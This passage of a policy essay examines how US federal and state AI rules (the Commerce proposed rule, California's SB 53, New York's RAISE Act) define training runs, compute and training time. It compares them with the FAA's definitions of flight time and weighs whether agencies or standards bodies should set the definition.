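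The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order. In September, it proposed a permanent rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Every quarter, companies would report to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security any training run above 10²⁶ operations and any large cluster, including those planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

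The proposal defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". This covers both pretraining and post-training but leaves unclear where one run ends and another begins. The boundary matters because the proposed threshold applied to a training run, while the order's threshold applied to a model. A developer might use 7 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and, months later, 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The model's total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ would exceed the order's threshold, but if the two stages are separate runs, neither would exceed the threshold in the proposed rule.

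Commerce was more careful about how to count operations. A chip trains a model largely by multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, and its proposal counted this as two operations. A developer who counted it as one could report 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 1.5 × 10²⁶. The proposal also measured a cluster's speed "without sparsity". Sparsity is a technique that skips some of the arithmetic and can double a chip's advertised speed.

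The department also dropped the condition that a cluster had to be in a single data centre, and raised the minimum connection speed to 300 gigabits per second. A company could no longer avoid reporting a cluster by splitting it between two buildings joined by a fast enough link. But a cluster with 200-gigabit connections, which the order covered, would no longer count.

The quarterly schedule could have missed short runs. Suppose a company files its notice on 15 April and decides the next day to train a model on a cluster of the reportable size. If it starts on 20 April and reaches 40% utilisation, it finishes on 19 May, 57 days before its next notice is due. But companies plan such large runs well ahead, so the six-month forecast would have caught most of them.

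Public comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump revoked the underlying order on 20 January 2025. Commerce doesn't appear to have finished the rule.

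### The rules in late 2026

California's SB 53, the first state law on frontier models, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". The developer in the earlier example would therefore have to add the operations from its two stages, and its model would be covered.

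New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments that bring the act closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

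The shared definition still has gaps. For example, it doesn't mention synthetic data, which the European Commission counts. If a developer spends 9.2 × 10²⁵ operations on training and 1.5 × 10²⁵ on generating training examples, the model is above 10²⁶ by the Commission's method but possibly not by California's. Neither state asks developers for training time. Their transparency reports must include a model's release date, but not the dates training started and finished.

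The two states differ more in who can fix such gaps. An earlier version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power to address opposition to the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that changes take effect only if the Legislature adopts them.

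New York's law, published by the New York State Senate, gives more power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can make rules to implement the law, consider new reporting requirements and recommend amendments, but it can't change the 10²⁶ threshold. Without a new law, it could probably decide how to treat synthetic data and might be able to require training dates.

The federal government has no binding equivalent. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump's Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, expands voluntary security oversight of "covered frontier models" but doesn't require a licence. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that the framework gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details, so outsiders can't tell whether the framework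 has a working definition of training. Two members of the House have published a draft law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (EY, 2026).

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, is an obvious candidate to draft a definition of training time. It develops measurement methods and standards but doesn't regulate AI companies. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known until June 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and works on voluntary standards. CAISI could write the definition, but another body would have to make it binding.

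| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What counts as training | Who can change the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | Not defined | Secretary of Commerce, after consulting other departments |
| Commerce's proposed rule | Never finished | Any process by which a model learns from data | Commerce Department |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
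| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Legislature, though a state office can make implementing rules |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary framework | Not public | The president and federal agencies |

### The case for an agency

An agency can give a term one meaning that every company has to use. The Commerce Department's note on multiplication and addition, for example, settled a possible disagreement of a factor of two in a single sentence. Engineers might have reached the same answer without the department, which was following an industry convention. But a company that preferred a different convention could have ignored the engineers' choice, while a final rule would have been binding.

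An agency also has no financial stake in where training ends. The California report on frontier AI policy, by Bommasani and colleagues, treats measurability as important partly because companies often have to work out for themselves whether a rule applies. If the quantity is hard to measure, a company near the threshold can choose the answer it prefers, and outsiders may never know that it made a choice.

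Outsiders already depend on companies for this information. In early 2025, Anthropic contacted Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, after he published an article about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It told him that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model", according to a note that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. Mollick had no way to check the statement, though it may well be accurate.

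An agency with the right legal powers could check the training times that developers report. The Commerce Department based its proposed rule on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. Under the proposal, the department could also have required a company to correct an incomplete answer within 14 days. A standards committee can recommend that developers keep job logs and checkpoint hashes, but it can't make them hand over those records.

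Lawmakers can also require an agency to keep a definition current. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider how early a developer can know that the law applies, how simple that is to determine, and whether anyone else can verify it. These tests are also sensible for a definition of training time. The date of the last change to the weights is simple to determine and verify, but nobody can know it for certain in advance.

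In November 2026, California's governor published recommendations that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards for AI developers (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations would also require independent testing through every stage of training and let the state cap recursive self-improvement. If legislators adopt them, officials will need to know when training begins and ends.

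### How the Federal Aviation Administration defines flight time

American aviation regulations offer an example of a short, binding definition of time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits how many hours an airline pilot can fly, so it has to define flight time. For powered aircraft, flight time starts when the aircraft "moves under its own power for the purpose of flight" and ends when it "comes to rest after landing".

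The FAA uses a different measure, time in service, for maintenance records. It runs from when the aircraft leaves the ground until it touches down. Under European rules on pilots' working hours, flight time starts when the aircraft first leaves its parking place to take off, even if a tug is pushing it, and ends once the aircraft has parked and its engines are off.

Suppose a tug pushes an airliner back from the gate at 9:00. The aircraft starts to taxi under its own power at 9:06, queues for the runway and takes off at 9:45. It lands at 11:15, stops at the gate at 11:25 and shuts down its engines at 11:27.

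| Measure | Start | Stop | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA flight time | 9:06 | 11:25 | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| FAA time in service | 9:45 | 11:15 | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| European flight time | 9:00 | 11:27 | 2 hours 27 minutes |

The choice matters because FAA rules normally limit a passenger airline's pilots to 1,000 hours of flight time in any 365 days. A pilot could make this trip 431 times before reaching the limit. If the FAA counted only time in the air, the same limit would allow 666 trips.

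The FAA counts time spent queuing for the runway as flight time because the pilot is working. It excludes that time from the aircraft's time in service, which measures wear from flying. A regulator could likewise use two measures for AI training, with elapsed time for deadlines and accelerator-hours for compute.

The comparison is weaker at the end of a run. An aircraft visibly stops at the gate, and its next departure is clearly a new flight, but a model's weights can sit unchanged for a month and then be trained further. A definition of training time therefore needs a rule for resumed training, which the FAA's definition of flight time doesn't need. The FAA also had to include the purpose of a movement, so that taxiing to a hangar for repairs doesn't count as flight time. A regulator would have a similar problem separating the main training run from trials.

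### Expertise, speed and politics

The people who best understand training clusters mostly work for AI companies. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes this as part of the reasoning behind SB 53. The law lets companies design their own methods for managing risk, while government bodies check the results. An agency without enough engineers might copy whatever definition the companies suggest.

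Defining training time needs much less expertise than judging whether a model is safe, and few companies are involved. The Commerce Department estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above its thresholds in 2024, and that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year answering its survey. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its office, so the staff won't depend entirely on the state budget. California recently passed laws to recognise independent organisations that assess AI systems and to register AI auditors, and both could check training records. An agency could also borrow engineers from CAISI or ask companies to comment on a draft without letting them vote on it.

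Federal rulemaking is slow compared with AI development. An agency normally publishes a draft, collects comments, responds to the important ones and then issues a final rule, which companies can challenge in court. The Commerce Department took more than ten months just to publish its draft. By the time it finished, developers might have changed how they train models.

Standards bodies aren't obviously faster than agencies. ISO/IEC TS 42112 took at least 21 months and still didn't define training time. An agency can act quickly if the law gives it interim terms to use, as Commerce showed with its survey. The slow process also helps companies, which can't plan around a definition that changes every few months.

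Political control is a more serious problem. Executive Order 14110 and its definitions lasted less than 15 months. A completed rule would have been harder to remove, because an agency usually has to repeat public notice and comment to repeal one. But officials can use broad powers unpredictably. Lawfare reports that on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A company might reasonably worry about letting the same department decide when its training ended, especially if a long waiting period depended on the answer.

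Legislators could reduce this risk by putting the start and stop events in the law and leaving only technical details to an agency, but mistakes would then take longer to fix, as California may find with synthetic data. New York's arrangement is a reasonable compromise, since its office can fill gaps in the law but can't change the threshold.

### Conflicting definitions and consensus standards

If every government writes its own definition, a developer may have to calculate several training times for the same model. For example, the EU could use its power under Article 53(5) of the AI Act to count pauses in training, while New York left them out. A company would then truthfully report 100 days to the EU and 90 to New York, and a journalist who saw both figures might suspect the company of lying.

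Differing definitions are more a nuisance than a reason to have no definition. In the airport example, European and American flight times differ by eight minutes, and an airline can calculate both from the same log. A developer with dated records of every job could likewise calculate training time under each definition. Conflicts matter more when the rules require different behaviour. If California started a waiting period at the last change to the weights and another state started it at the end of pretraining, a company operating in both would have to follow the later date.

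SB 53 offers a partial solution. It requires the Department of Technology, in its yearly recommendations, to align with definitions in federal law or regulation where that fits the California law's purposes, and to consider thresholds in federal guidance and international standards. A NIST definition would count only as guidance, but California could still adopt it.

American law also favours consensus standards. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be illegal or impractical. Under the White House's Circular A-119, which explains how agencies should apply this policy, a standard can include definitions of terms. A federal agency that wrote its own definition of training time when a suitable standard existed would have to justify that decision.

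The policy makes sense because companies are more likely to follow a method that their engineers helped write, and the government saves the cost of developing one. But agencies have no suitable standard to adopt, because neither TS 42112 nor MLPerf has a stop event that suits frontier runs. The 1995 act also binds only federal agencies, so California and New York can write their own definitions.

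### Whether time and compute measure the wrong thing

A more basic objection is that governments shouldn't care how long a model trained or how much compute it used, because neither shows what the model can do. Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticized compute thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. Improved methods have since made this objection much stronger.

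In December 2026, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on LessWrong summarised Anthropic as saying that its frontier models mostly use no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and often considerably less. This is slightly broader than the original statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote on X about "most of the Claude models we released this year", including some that advanced the frontier. He later clarified that the figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that the wording does not rule out higher figures for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable.

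Even the narrower statement counts against a 10²⁶ threshold. If it is right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 aren't frontier models under SB 53, although some of them were among the most capable in the world. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but it wouldn't have to publish SB 53's transparency report for the models below it.

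backslashN was more worried about international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. The arithmetic supports that worry. A cluster a tenth the size of the one in Executive Order 14110, or roughly 10,000 H100s, would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation. But it could finish a run of 3 × 10²⁵ in 87 days. If "considerably less" means something like that, a company could train a very capable model on a cluster that nobody had to report.

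Compute thresholds still have an advantage over capability tests because a developer can estimate compute before training starts. A test can only show what a model can do once it is at least partly trained, and the result depends on which test the regulator picks. A regulator could use both, with a lower compute threshold to decide which models need testing and the tests to decide which need stricter rules. California has an early chance to consider this approach, since the Department of Technology's first recommendations must address whether the definition of "frontier model" still describes models at the frontier.

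McCandlish's statement also shows why an outside check would help. Lawmakers deciding whether to lower the threshold would have to rely on Anthropic's own compute totals, while an agency with records of each run could estimate the totals itself.

Training time would be an even worse threshold than compute, but that is not an objection to its other uses. A waiting period needs an end date whether lawmakers choose the covered models by compute, capability or revenue. Flight time doesn't measure how well a pilot flies either, but the FAA needs it to enforce a limit on pilots' working hours.

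### Three ways to divide the work

An agency could write the definition itself, which would give the government the most control and make it easiest to add record-keeping requirements. New York's office could probably do this for reporting. But a small staff might choose an impractical event, or a new administration might abandon the work.

A federal agency could instead wait for a consensus standard and adopt it. This fits federal policy best and would probably produce better technical details, such as how to log a change in the number of chips. But companies would heavily influence the definition, and they would have little reason to hurry if no rule could take effect until the standard was finished. Updates could also be slow, because a federal rule that incorporates a standard normally covers only one edition, and the agency has to amend the rule before a newer edition applies.

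Alternatively, an agency or the law itself could set a default definition and replace it if a good enough consensus standard appears. Executive Order 14110 similarly set interim thresholds that applied until Commerce set better ones.

| Arrangement | When a definition would be available | Who has most influence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency writes it | After rulemaking, probably a year or more | Officials | Technical mistakes or political reversal |
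| Agency adopts a consensus standard | After the standard and then rulemaking, probably several years | Companies and standards experts | Delay, or a definition that suits the companies |
| Default until a standard exists | As soon as the default takes effect | Officials or legislators at first, then standards experts | A poor default becomes permanent |

The default seems best for waiting periods because neither a normal rulemaking nor a new ISO standard could be ready by 1 April 2027, when the wait in California's SB 27 would take effect. The bill starts the wait at the last change to the weights, which could serve as the default while experts worked out how to treat small safety fixes and models that change every week.

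A stricter default would lead to a standard sooner. If the default let companies start a waiting period at the end of pretraining, they would be happy to keep it and could stall the committee for years. If every change to the weights restarted the wait, companies would want a more practical standard as soon as possible. The agency would then have to make sure the replacement wasn't simply more lenient. It could refuse any standard that lacked clear start and stop events, relied on records that an auditor couldn't check, or wasn't free for the public to read.

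A definition used for ordinary documentation is less urgent, and companies have less reason to manipulate it. NIST could publish a voluntary definition with a simple form for dates, pauses and accelerator-hours, and revise it after a few companies have tried it. California and New York could then decide whether to require it.
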